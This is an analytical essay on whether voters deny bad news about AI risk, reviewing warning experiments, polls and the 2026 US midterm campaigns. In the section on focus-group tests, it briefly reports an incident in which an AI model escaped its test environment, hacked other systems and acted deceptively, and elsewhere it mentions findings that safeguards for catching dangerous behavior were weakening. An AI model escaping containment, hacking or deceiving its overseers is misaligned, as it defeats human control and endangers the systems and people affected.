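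As the foreign threat grows, bad news becomes more painful and domestic rules become less useful. In the third row, a voter supports the strict policy only if they think the probability of severe harm is at least 50%. A Bayesian voter who accepted the strong alarm from earlier would put that probability at only 43% and would vote for the mild policy without any denial. Fatalism about foreign AI and disbelief in the danger therefore lead to the same vote, and researchers would need separate survey questions to tell them apart.

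In the rows with a total loss of 50, Δ is far above 1 unless strict rules would almost certainly prevent the disaster. Even a 3% chance of the disaster happening despite the rules rules out the efficient equilibrium, so voters have a strong reason to ignore bad news. But voters who ignore it still put the probability of severe harm at 20%, which is usually more than enough to justify strict rules against a disaster this large. The mild policy always wins only if voters think the disaster has a more than 92% chance of happening despite strict rules, or if they initially think severe harm is much less likely than 20%.

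So the failure Denter describes is most likely when voters think the rules would achieve little compared with their cost, or when they start with a very low estimate of the danger. It is not most likely for the largest AI disasters, as long as voters accept how large those could be. If voters doubt that the rules are worth their cost, an international agreement that lowered *f* would help by making domestic rules more worthwhile and bad news easier to face.

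The efficient equilibrium also depends on what kind of strict rules the candidates propose. In Denter's formula, a strict policy causes a loss of 1 when the danger is mild but no separate loss when it is severe. This may be roughly right for a licensing system that delays safe products in the mild state and blocks mainly dangerous ones in the severe state. It is less convincing for a general pause on AI development, which would delay useful medicines in both states. If the pause causes a loss of 1 in both states, a voter who expects it loses 1 if the danger is mild and 1 + Δ if it is severe, so the severe state is never more comfortable to believe in. With a pause, trust in government would then not be enough to make voters accept bad news, however small Δ was.

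The two disclosures also give voters different impressions of how much harm is avoidable. Anthropic described problems along with its response, which included turning off live internet access in internal evaluations and changing how it trains its models. A reader could reasonably conclude that such behavior is worrying but manageable. UK AISI's findings are harder to read this way because they concern the weakening of methods for catching dangerous behavior. They are evidence both that severe harm is more likely and that rules relying on those methods would prevent less of it. A report on failing safeguards can therefore change voters' views of both Δ and the state, which Denter's model does not allow for.

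## Experiments with warnings about AI

If the unavoidable loss from AI is large, voters in Denter's basic model keep their existing beliefs after an alarming report. In experiments with thousands of people, warnings about AI do change beliefs on average. But none of the experiments below asked people to choose between candidates afterwards, and hardly any checked whether the change lasted.

### Headlines about catastrophe

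In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI escaping human control and threatening humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ more in content than in tone.

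The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that are not significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Scale | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1–10 | | | +0.31* |
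| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–10 | | | +0.14* |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it, and there is no consistent sign that they became less concerned about present harms. The only such sign, the drop of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June.

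The increase in concern about catastrophe is small, at 0.28 points, or 7% of the distance from one end of the five-point scale to the other. It is still more than the basic model allows, since voters who ignored all bad news would not have changed their ratings. But the average would also have risen by 0.28 if 14% of participants had raised their rating by two points and the other 86% had ignored the headlines completely. With the earlier numbers, the strict policy can lose its majority when only about one voter in seven ignores bad news, so the result does not rule out enough denial to change an election.

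It is also hard to say how far the ratings should have moved. A headline about a possible catastrophe may contain little evidence, in which case a small change is the right response. Denter's claim is about people who change their beliefs less than the evidence warrants, so testing it requires some measure of how much change the evidence warrants.

Participants rated catastrophe as less likely than present harms, but gave the two about the same score for impact. If they thought a threat to humanity would be no worse than biased algorithms, they had no special reason to dread it, and the experiments could not have triggered the denial that the model describes. But a ten-point scale may leave too little room to express the difference. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about their feelings towards AI, their support for AI policies and their willingness to sign a petition, but the article's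 main text does not report those results.

### Believing a warning without acting on it

Catastrophic warnings look less effective when researchers ask what would make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, people saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition or contact their representative.

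Of the six themes, jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups. Its best result was fourth, among people aged 18 to 24.

These rankings are relative, because participants had to call one message the least motivating in every round, even if all 18 messages had moved them or none had. The test therefore shows that people say messages about jobs motivate them more than messages about extinction do, but it does not show that warnings of extinction have no effect.

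This is compatible with what Hoes and Gilardi found. A person can read that AI might escape human control, come to think it somewhat more likely, and still feel more inclined to write to Congress about their daughter's chatbot than about that risk. In that case the warning has changed the person's belief, and the obstacle to acting on it is low salience or a feeling that nothing can be done.

Trippenbach and colleagues prefer an explanation closer to Denter's. They draw on terror management theory from psychology, according to which people reminded of death become defensive and cling to their existing worldview. They also suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this happens with AI.

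The researchers' own results count somewhat against the first explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. The theme of children came second, and in focus groups on it, participants kept returning to two teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. People seem able to engage with frightening stories when they can picture them.

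Trippenbach and colleagues openly want the public to press for AI regulation. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to testing and liability rules that also protect against catastrophe. They are worried about extinction themselves, so they had no obvious wish to see that theme fail, but the ranking supports the campaign strategy they recommend. It also measures what people say would move them, which can differ from what does.

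Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, offered 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy a choice of petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43% said they would sign one, but only about 3% signed when the survey gave them a link to the real petition at the end.

Before making that choice, some participants had read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and the economy.

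| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this to about 71% but didn't make people more willing to sign. The same gap between opinion and action thus appeared on the theme that Trippenbach and colleagues found most motivating.

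The pessimistic statement changed more minds than the optimistic one. People who avoid unpleasant beliefs would be expected to respond more to the optimistic one, as the students did to good news when they forecast their own income. The pessimistic and balanced statements also affected concern about job losses mostly among people who had started out optimistic, so these people did not simply dismiss unwelcome information. However, none of the statements significantly increased people's worry about losing their own job, and people who had read one seemed, if anything, slightly more hopeful about their own prospects. That could be self-protection, although a nurse or a plumber can learn very little about their own job from a politician's speech about the economy.

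About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found that the effects on policy views had disappeared. If fear were the reason, the effect of the pessimistic statement should have faded faster than that of the optimistic one. The follow-up can't show whether it did, because the optimistic statement had so little effect in the first survey. A US presidential election and the fall of the German government also took place between the two surveys. The reason hardly matters to a candidate, since a warning that wears off in two months is of little use unless it comes shortly before the vote.

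### Making the danger seem closer

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told Americans that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to the abstract reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the three forecasts taken together made the 2,440 participants more concerned about unemployment but did not increase support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income.

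UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast raised worry significantly on its own. This would make sense if people could face a distant threat but not an imminent one. Menon and Zhang suggest a simpler reason, that people found the 2060 forecast more believable. The survey took place in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. But the forecasts' effects differed too little to support either explanation with much confidence. People who read that the change was imminent were not significantly more or less alarmed than those who read the other forecasts.

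### Real incidents and expert warnings

Most of these warnings were predictions, but by the summer of 2026, message testers could use something that had already happened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions to a script as they listened. In late July, they heard a script that used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as evidence that AI could be catastrophic. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

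In August, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that talk of catastrophe no longer sounded like scaremongering to participants.

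The audience was horrified and became more convinced, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reject the most frightening news. Distrust fits the result better, since conservatives doubted the executives but the same claim became credible when an event supported it. However, Engagious gives no figures and did not assign people to the two scripts at random. The August script also differed in other ways, such as admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing a weak argument about AI making people dumber. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for regulation and was not trying to isolate the effect of one incident.

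In July the participants had already supported six specific measures, including government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Some liberals then expected companies to break the rules or officials to enforce them badly. In Denter's model, low trust of this kind should push people towards denial, but these participants seem to have accepted the danger despite distrusting the government. A few remarks in focus groups are weak evidence, however. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement, which would reduce the loss that domestic rules cannot prevent.

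Beliefs changed much more at a public talk and discussion at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more, and those whose estimates rose more tended to become more confident. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority.

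People who avoid the subject of human extinction presumably don't choose to spend an evening hearing about it. The audience also started at 50%, far above the threshold at which the earlier voters wanted the strict policy, so they would have favored it even if they had completely denied the new evidence. The wording of the question may have helped too. The question was about the risk if AI development went ahead "unimpeded", which suggests that somebody could impede it and so avoid the harm. In the model, avoidable harm gives people a reason to support strict rules.

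More evidence on jobs should follow. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a trial with fieldwork planned for June 2026, randomly assigns people to different videos and measures support for AI regulation as one of its main outcomes. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI* is closer to Denter's subject in one respect, because it measures anxiety as well as policy support after correcting people's beliefs about the risk to their own jobs. Neither covers the catastrophic harms for which the model predicts the most denial.

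### Disliking AI and fearing it

People can also misjudge evidence about AI for reasons unrelated to peace of mind. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) gave more than 4,000 Germans small tables of results and asked which of two systems had done better. In one table, 348 people were satisfied with how clerks had handled their parking permits and 98 were not. For an AI system, 202 were satisfied and 41 were not. The AI system did better, satisfying 83% of people compared with 78%, but anyone who looked only at the largest number would choose the clerks.

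Other participants saw the same figures with neutral labels, such as "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Their opinions about AI made no difference to their answers, but opinions did matter when the labels mentioned AI. In the parking example, people were about 20 percentage points more likely to get the answer right if it strongly suited their attitude to AI, and over 20 points less likely if it strongly contradicted that attitude. Hemesath and Tepe found a similar bias in judgments of self-driving cars. In a third case, which involved AI predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend after release, unwelcome results made people less accurate, but welcome ones did not make them more accurate.

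Views on regulation had a much weaker influence. They clearly biased judgment only in the case of prisoners, where people were up to 15 points less accurate when the result conflicted with their view. The measure of these views was weak, because the survey's questions about regulation did not fit together well and the main analysis used only one of them. Still, the results suggest that Germans judge AI more by how they feel about it than by whether they want the state to control it.

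Some of those feelings are fears, since the attitude scale partly measures whether people find AI sinister. But the bias is the opposite of what Denter's model predicts. Under the model, people who were frightened of self-driving cars and wanted to feel better should have readily noticed that the cars had fewer dangerous failures. People who thought poorly of AI were instead worse at noticing this, because they were defending their opinion even though it was uncomfortable.

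If voters treat safety reports the same way, AI enthusiasts will dismiss findings that a model behaved badly, and people who dislike AI will believe them at once. Whether the mild policy wins will then depend on how many voters of each kind there are. Hemesath and Tepe did not study voting, and they acknowledge that some participants may have doubted the figures because of their stated source.

### An experiment that would test the model

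A direct test would vary how much people have to fear while keeping the evidence the same, as the flood insurance lottery suggested earlier would. In the model, how much they have to fear depends on the unavoidable loss, Δ, and on the policy they expect. Neither should change a Bayesian voter's belief or vote.

The cleanest version would take place in a laboratory, with money at stake. The design below is not from any of the studies.

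1. Participants receive £10 at the start, so that a bad result feels like a loss.
2. A computer decides whether the group is in the severe state, which has a probability of 20%, or the mild one.
3. A needless strict policy costs everyone £2. In half the groups Δ is 2, so the severe state costs each person £10 under the mild policy and £4 under the strict one. In the other half Δ is 0.5, and the costs are £7 and £1.
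4. The computer announces which policy it will impose. There is a 5% chance that it will let the group's vote decide instead, so participants still have a reason to vote carefully.
5. Everyone sees an ambiguous picture that gives some evidence about the state, then states a probability of severe harm, with a reward for accuracy, and votes.
6. The result comes a week later, which gives people time to dread it. The researchers ask about anxiety, and ask for the probability again, the day before.

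A separate group with nothing to lose would first look at the same pictures, to show what people conclude from them when they are not afraid. Suppose an alarming picture leads this group to put the probability of severe harm at 43%, as the strong alarm did earlier. The table shows how much better, in units of £2, a participant in the main experiment would feel by ignoring the picture and continuing to believe the probability is 20%.

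| | Strict policy 95% likely | Mild policy 95% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Δ = 0.5 | −0.07 | 0.75 |
| Δ = 2 | 0.27 | 1.10 |

Believing the alarm is more comfortable than ignoring it only in the top left cell. The basic model predicts that people there will accept it and that everyone else's belief will stay at 20%. If self-deception takes effort, denial should become more common as the numbers rise and be most common in the bottom right cell. Equal beliefs in all four groups would be strong evidence against fear as the cause of denial, at least for losses of this size.

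Losing £10 is very different from losing control of AI, so the researchers would also need a survey with real evidence, such as an evaluation of a new AI model. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to rate AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk", which is useful for comparing attitudes but mixes the probability of harm with its size. To test Denter's model, the researchers would need to ask people for a numerical estimate of the probability alone, before and after they read the evaluation. They would also need a comparison group that reads an equally informative but reassuring result, because voters in Denter's model should accept reassuring evidence eagerly.

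Varying the expected policy is harder outside the laboratory. If people hear that Congress is about to pass strict rules, they may infer that Congress knows something alarming. To avoid this, the survey could say the bill is more likely to pass for a reason unrelated to the danger, such as a change in voting procedure. Varying the unavoidable loss has a similar problem, since a more extreme scenario may sound less believable even to someone who isn't afraid of it. The laboratory version would have to come first because its probabilities are known.

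Some people may protect themselves by never reading the evaluation, so the survey should let them decline it. University of Zurich's *strategic ignorance* describes an experiment of this kind with 2,031 people in India. The researchers told some participants about simple ways to reduce their exposure to air pollution, then asked participants whether they wanted to know how much it shortens life. An AI version would have to describe effective laws instead, because one person can do little about a dangerous model. It could also tell people how many others had declined to read the evaluation. Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo (2025) predict in *Heads in the Sand* that avoidance can spread much like the denial that Bénabou and Tirole describe.

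Finally, participants would choose between two candidates who differ on AI and on one other issue, such as taxes. Someone who believes the alarming evaluation but still votes on taxes cares more about taxes, whereas someone who rejects it only when the loss is large and no remedy is expected is behaving as Denter describes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that expected policy changes the vote by five points more when Δ is small than when it is large, the researchers would need roughly 3,100 people in each of the four groups who read the alarming evaluation. The total, over 12,000, is somewhat more than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for all three of their experiments.

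## The 2026 US midterm elections

On November 3, 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Democrats won control of Congress, and groups with a stake in AI policy spent more than in any earlier election.

Applied to this election, Denter's account implies that most voters started out thinking severe harm too unlikely to justify strict rules, and that both candidates in a typical race offered the mild policy. If strict rules would prevent most of the harm, it also implies that voters doubted the government would choose the right policy. Voters did doubt the government, but most also said AI worried them, and some candidates campaigned on that worry.

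### What voters told pollsters

Four polls bear most directly on what voters believed. The first is by the online magazine The Argument, and Jain (2026) reports it in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The second is by the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with the research institute NORC, and Labow (2026) presents it in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The third is by Reuters/Ipsos, and the figures below come from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. The fourth covers Iowa and Ohio and is by Inquire, a firm run by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt. Stanciuc (2026) gives its results in *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*.

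| Poll | Dates and sample | Result | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument | May 29–June 3; 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI; 6% listed AI among their two top issues | The magazine |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28; 2,140 adults | 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 8% "too slow" | The Associated Press and NORC |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 30–October 5; registered voters | 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future | Reuters |
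| Inquire | October 19–22; 501 likely voters in Iowa, 504 in Ohio | 67% in each state wanted "reasonable AI safety measures" even if the US was not always first in the AI race | The polling memo doesn't say |

These answers are hard to reconcile with an unworried electorate. In the basic model, nobody becomes more worried than they were at the start when the unavoidable loss is large. By the autumn of 2026, voters had heard months of bad news about AI. If most of them now thought severe harm likely enough to justify strict rules, either they had thought so from the start, so the model's condition on the prior fails, or the news had changed their minds, so they had not ignored it. In either case, the mild policy should not have been a sure winner.

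That argument holds only if voters' beliefs are strong enough to justify strict rules. This is hard to judge from some of the poll wording, because few people would oppose "reasonable" measures of any kind. In the Inquire poll, each of ten specific proposals had at least 73% support in both states, and government safety testing before release had 85% in Iowa and 87% in Ohio. However, respondents could support all ten without giving anything up.

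Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on September 30, found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development. On the pace of development, 30% chose the option closest to a strict policy, which was for companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Another 47% wanted companies to slow down, so the median respondent wanted slower development.

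### Why a poll answer is not the model's prior

A voter's prior, *q*, is what they believe before seeing any evidence. People polled in October 2026 had already seen some evidence, so their answers are closer to the beliefs voters hold at the end of the model.

The 27% in The Argument's poll is also a share of people, whereas *q* is a probability in one person's head. Suppose the 27% who called extinction likely each gave severe harm a probability of 60%, and everyone else gave it 5%. The average belief would be about 20%, and with the earlier threshold of 25%, only 27% of voters would want the strict policy. If everyone else gave severe harm 30% instead, every voter would want it. The poll result would be 27% in both cases. The second case is quite possible, because a person can think extinction unlikely and still expect AI to do severe harm.

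"Concern" is even harder to convert into a probability. Quinnipiac's poll found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 38% of adults were "very" concerned. Someone can reasonably be very concerned about a 5% chance of extinction. A 5% chance would also be enough to justify strict rules if they would prevent most of a very large loss.

Two polls that repeated questions from March suggest that beliefs changed little. In September, 53% of adults told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* puts the share of likely voters who think the government needs to regulate AI at 64%, up from 61% in March, a change within the margin of error. The Hugging Face incident and a wave of public warnings from people in the industry came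 between the earlier and later polls.

These answers changed very little over a frightening summer. Denial could explain that, but many voters may already have been convinced, and others may not have heard about the incident, as most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not. Also, neither question was about catastrophe.

### Worried voters who vote on other things

In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues, while only about 2% thought extinction likely and did put AI there. So roughly 7% of people who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding could account for the whole difference, so believing that AI would probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on how much AI mattered to a person's vote.

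AI also ranked last of 13 issues in a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, although half of them said the technology was moving too fast (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns for AI safety, sponsored the poll. Bores had reason to want AI to rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

Voters who give AI low priority aren't necessarily making a mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about AI, said before the election that AI was not most Americans' top concern and should not be. A voter may also think extinction is likely but see no candidate who could prevent it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, in which 58%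 opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. People who expect to lose control whoever wins have no reason to choose between candidates on that basis.

### Whether voters trusted the government on AI

Few Americans seem to have expected the government to choose the right policy on AI. In a Reuters poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said the administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI.

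In the model, voters accept bad news only if they are nearly certain that the strict policy will be adopted, even when the unavoidable loss is small. Someone who thinks Congress is not serious about AI is presumably far from certain, so distrust at this level should make denial very common. Yet 62% of voters in the same Reuters/Ipsos poll worried about AI getting out of control.

However, the questions don't measure trust separately from belief, because only people who think AI is risky have a reason to complain that the government takes the risks too lightly. A voter who thinks AI is safe and expects Congress to do nothing regardless of the evidence lacks trust in Denter's sense but would not complain. Pollsters could ask how likely strict rules would be if AI turned out to be very dangerous, and how likely if it turned out to be safe. A trusting voter would give a high probability in the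 first case and a low one in the second.

Quinnipiac's poll also found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People who distrust a company should be slow to believe its reassuring evaluations, whereas the frightened voters Denter describes would accept them eagerly. Distrust could therefore keep some voters worried even when they would rather not be.

### Which party voters trusted more

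Polls from the same few weeks disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI. In *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Rothschild (2026) reported on September 15 that Republicans led by two points, within the margin of error, in a New York Times/Siena poll. AI was the only issue in that poll on which they led. A week later, Rasmussen Reports announced that Democrats had a "significant advantage". Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) then put the Democrats 13 points ahead.

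| Poll | Interviews or release (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, or no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | released September 15 | 40% | 42% | |
| Rasmussen Reports | September 16–17 and 20 | "significant advantage" | | |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 23% | 21% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University | released September 29 | 42% | 29% | 13% |
| Inquire, Iowa | October 19–22 | 43% | 43% | |
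| Inquire, Ohio | October 19–22 | 39% | 43% | |

Some of the disagreement between polls may come from the answer options they offered. In the New York Times/Siena poll, 82% picked a party, compared with 44% in the AP-NORC poll, where nearly as many said that neither party would do a good job. Many people who name a party on AI are probably naming the one they usually vote for. Iowa and Ohio are also more Republican than the country overall, so a tie there does not contradict a Democratic lead nationally.

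Opinion may also have shifted. Trump attacked people who warn about AI in the same week that the New York Times/Siena results came out, so most of the interviews probably took place before those attacks. In polls conducted after the attacks, Rasmussen and Quinnipiac found Democrats ahead, but AP-NORC found the parties about even, so the evidence for a shift is not strong.

Another reason for the confusion, according to Rothschild, is that both parties kept changing their positions. In the model, voters compare two clear promises, but many real voters could not have said what either party was promising on AI.

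### What the candidates offered

Trump, who was not on the ballot, called concerns about the dangers of AI a "hoax" and argued that regulation would put American developers behind China. A candidate who cares only about winning would be unlikely to say this to an electorate that wants more regulation, but a president who isn't running again risks less by saying it.

Republicans who were running often took a different line. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) describes three of them:

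- Mike Rogers, the Senate nominee in Michigan, wanted to "slow down development of AI" so that the government could catch up, and called for a one-year halt to new data centers in the state.
- Jon Husted, a senator from Ohio, was sponsoring a bill to make data centers pay for the utilities they use.
- Ken Paxton, the Senate nominee in Texas, promised to regulate big technology companies and restrict how chatbots deal with children. He had not commented on the safety risks of the most advanced AI.

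All three lost, but Democrats did well nearly everywhere, so the losses are weak evidence of how voters judge AI platforms. Husted also faced Sherrod Brown in a race where the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million on Husted's side, White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

Rogers came closest to offering a strict policy. His opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, responded by telling voters that Rogers would "put whatever Donald Trump wants over you". This attack could not work in Denter's model, which assumes that the winner has to keep the promise. In a real election, a candidate whose party leader opposes regulation may gain very little by promising it.

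The Texas Democrat, James Talarico, focused on job losses and stricter export controls on AI chips, though he also talked about comprehensive federal rules. So both Texas candidates wanted to regulate AI, and both mostly emphasized harms that voters could easily picture. A candidate who had read the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues would do roughly the same.

Candidates can therefore compete to regulate AI while still offering something close to the mild policy on catastrophic harm. The Texas race could be an example, but the two candidates would also behave this way if they thought catastrophe unlikely, or if they only talked about what voters asked them about. The model requires candidates to privately think the danger is severe, and the campaigns give no evidence that either did.

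New York's 12th congressional district had the clearest contest over AI safety. Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, ran in the Democratic primary in June and finished second to Micah Lasher. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's defeat was therefore not a victory for the mild policy. If anything, the two leading candidates converged on regulation, as candidates in the Hotelling–Downs model would if the typical primary voter wanted it.

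### What the money bought

A Bayesian electorate could still get the mild policy if candidates feared the industry's money. In US elections, much of this money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on a race if they don't coordinate with the candidate.

The two main networks of AI super PACs were Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard in place of state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

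Most of the money went to the primaries, and a large part of it to Bores's race. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. In the general election, the networks mostly avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become.

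The table covers seven general election races in which at least one side of the AI debate had spent money, in some cases during the primary.

| Race | Whom the networks helped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: Graham (R) | Democrat won by 4.4 points |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: Flint (R) | Democrat ahead by 5.8 points when Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: Buckhout (R) | Democrat ahead by 3.3 points when Buckhout conceded |
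| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: Moskowitz (D); Public First: Singer (R) | Democrat won by 5.1 points |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: against Evans (R) | Democrat won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: Marques (R) | Democrat won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: Ricketts (R) | Republican beat an independent by 6.6 points |

Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of its four races and Public First in two of its four. A candidate's party predicted the result much better, since the Democrat won all six races in which one ran. The table contains no evidence that voters rewarded candidates for supporting either light or strict regulation.

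In South Carolina, AI and data center groups spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, according to differing estimates, to support Darline Graham. The spending may have hurt her. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

Election results can't show how many politicians kept quiet about AI to avoid becoming a target. Bores's race could have frightened some of them, since few can expect $15 million in support from the other side. That fear would lead to mild platforms for a reason unrelated to voters' beliefs.

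### Data centers on the ballot

Voters were far more decisive about data centers, the buildings whose computers train and run AI models. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests on November 3. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers and rejected 13 in favor of them (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require a review of data centers and other developments.

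The places that held these contests were probably not typical, because a town is more likely to hold a vote where a project has already caused a dispute. Still, losing 40 out of 41 is remarkable. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told Newsweek's post-election panel that Democratic and Republican areas had voted much alike.

The model gives a reason to expect little denial about data centers. A town that refuses one avoids nearly all the noise, water use and higher electricity bills it would have brought, so the unavoidable loss is close to zero. Voters also choose the policy themselves and don't have to trust a politician to enact it. If they expect to win, they can comfortably believe in the problem. But a much simpler explanation also works, which is that people can see a data center and read their electricity bills.

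People may vote against a data center for reasons other than concern about dangerous AI. In an October poll that Stanciuc cites, 71% of people said they would oppose a data center near them, while 56% of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll supported limits on building them. The questions and samples differ, but the gap suggests that some opponents would accept a data center elsewhere. But Persily thought that broader worries about AI also affected how people saw data centers, and the pollster Brent Buchanan heard focus group participants wonder whether the centers would expand surveillance.

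Buchanan's firm, the Republican pollster Cygnal, also asked voters after the election what had driven their vote. AI came last, at 1%. Chow (2026), however, argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centers had helped Democrats win. Both could be partly right, since a voter who was angry about a data center's effect on electricity prices might have given Cygnal the cost of living as their reason.

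Taken literally, the 1% is too small to have changed the close races above. If all of those voters in South Carolina had switched from Graham to Andrews because of AI, the margin would have moved by two points, and Andrews won by 4.4. But the share could have been higher in South Carolina than nationally, given how much of the campaign there was about data centers.

### Why worry decided so few votes

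A figure as low as Cygnal's 1% could also arise if the candidates had all offered the same AI policy. Even a voter who cares intensely about AI can't use it to choose between two candidates who make the same promise, whether that promise is strict or mild. Cygnal's result is therefore consistent with both the mild-policy equilibrium and one in which both parties offer the rules voters want.

The issue rankings don't have this problem, because people can name AI as a top issue even when the candidates agree. The Argument's 6% figure and AI's last place among 13 issues are the best evidence that AI had low salience in 2026. They also fit the other surveys, in which people wanted politicians to act on AI but did little about it themselves.

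Voters may also have had little reason to think carefully about AI. Suppose that choosing the mild policy in the severe state would cost each American $30,000, and that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of changing the policy. For a voter who counts only their own losses, voting correctly in the severe state is worth 0.03 cents, which is too little to justify reading an evaluation. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this "rational irrationality", meaning that people indulge the political beliefs they like because they lose almost nothing by being wrong.

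A voter who cared equally about the losses of all 340 million Americans would value the same vote at about $100,000. Many people say they vote for the good of the country, but they don't seem to study policy as if $100,000 were at stake.

People with no personal stake in being right about AI can also hold alarming beliefs. They lose nothing by telling a pollster that AI will probably end humanity, and doing so may be a way of expressing anger at technology companies. So the lack of a personal stake can explain why beliefs about AI are shallow, but not why they should lean towards the mild state. In most of these polls, they leaned towards the severe state.

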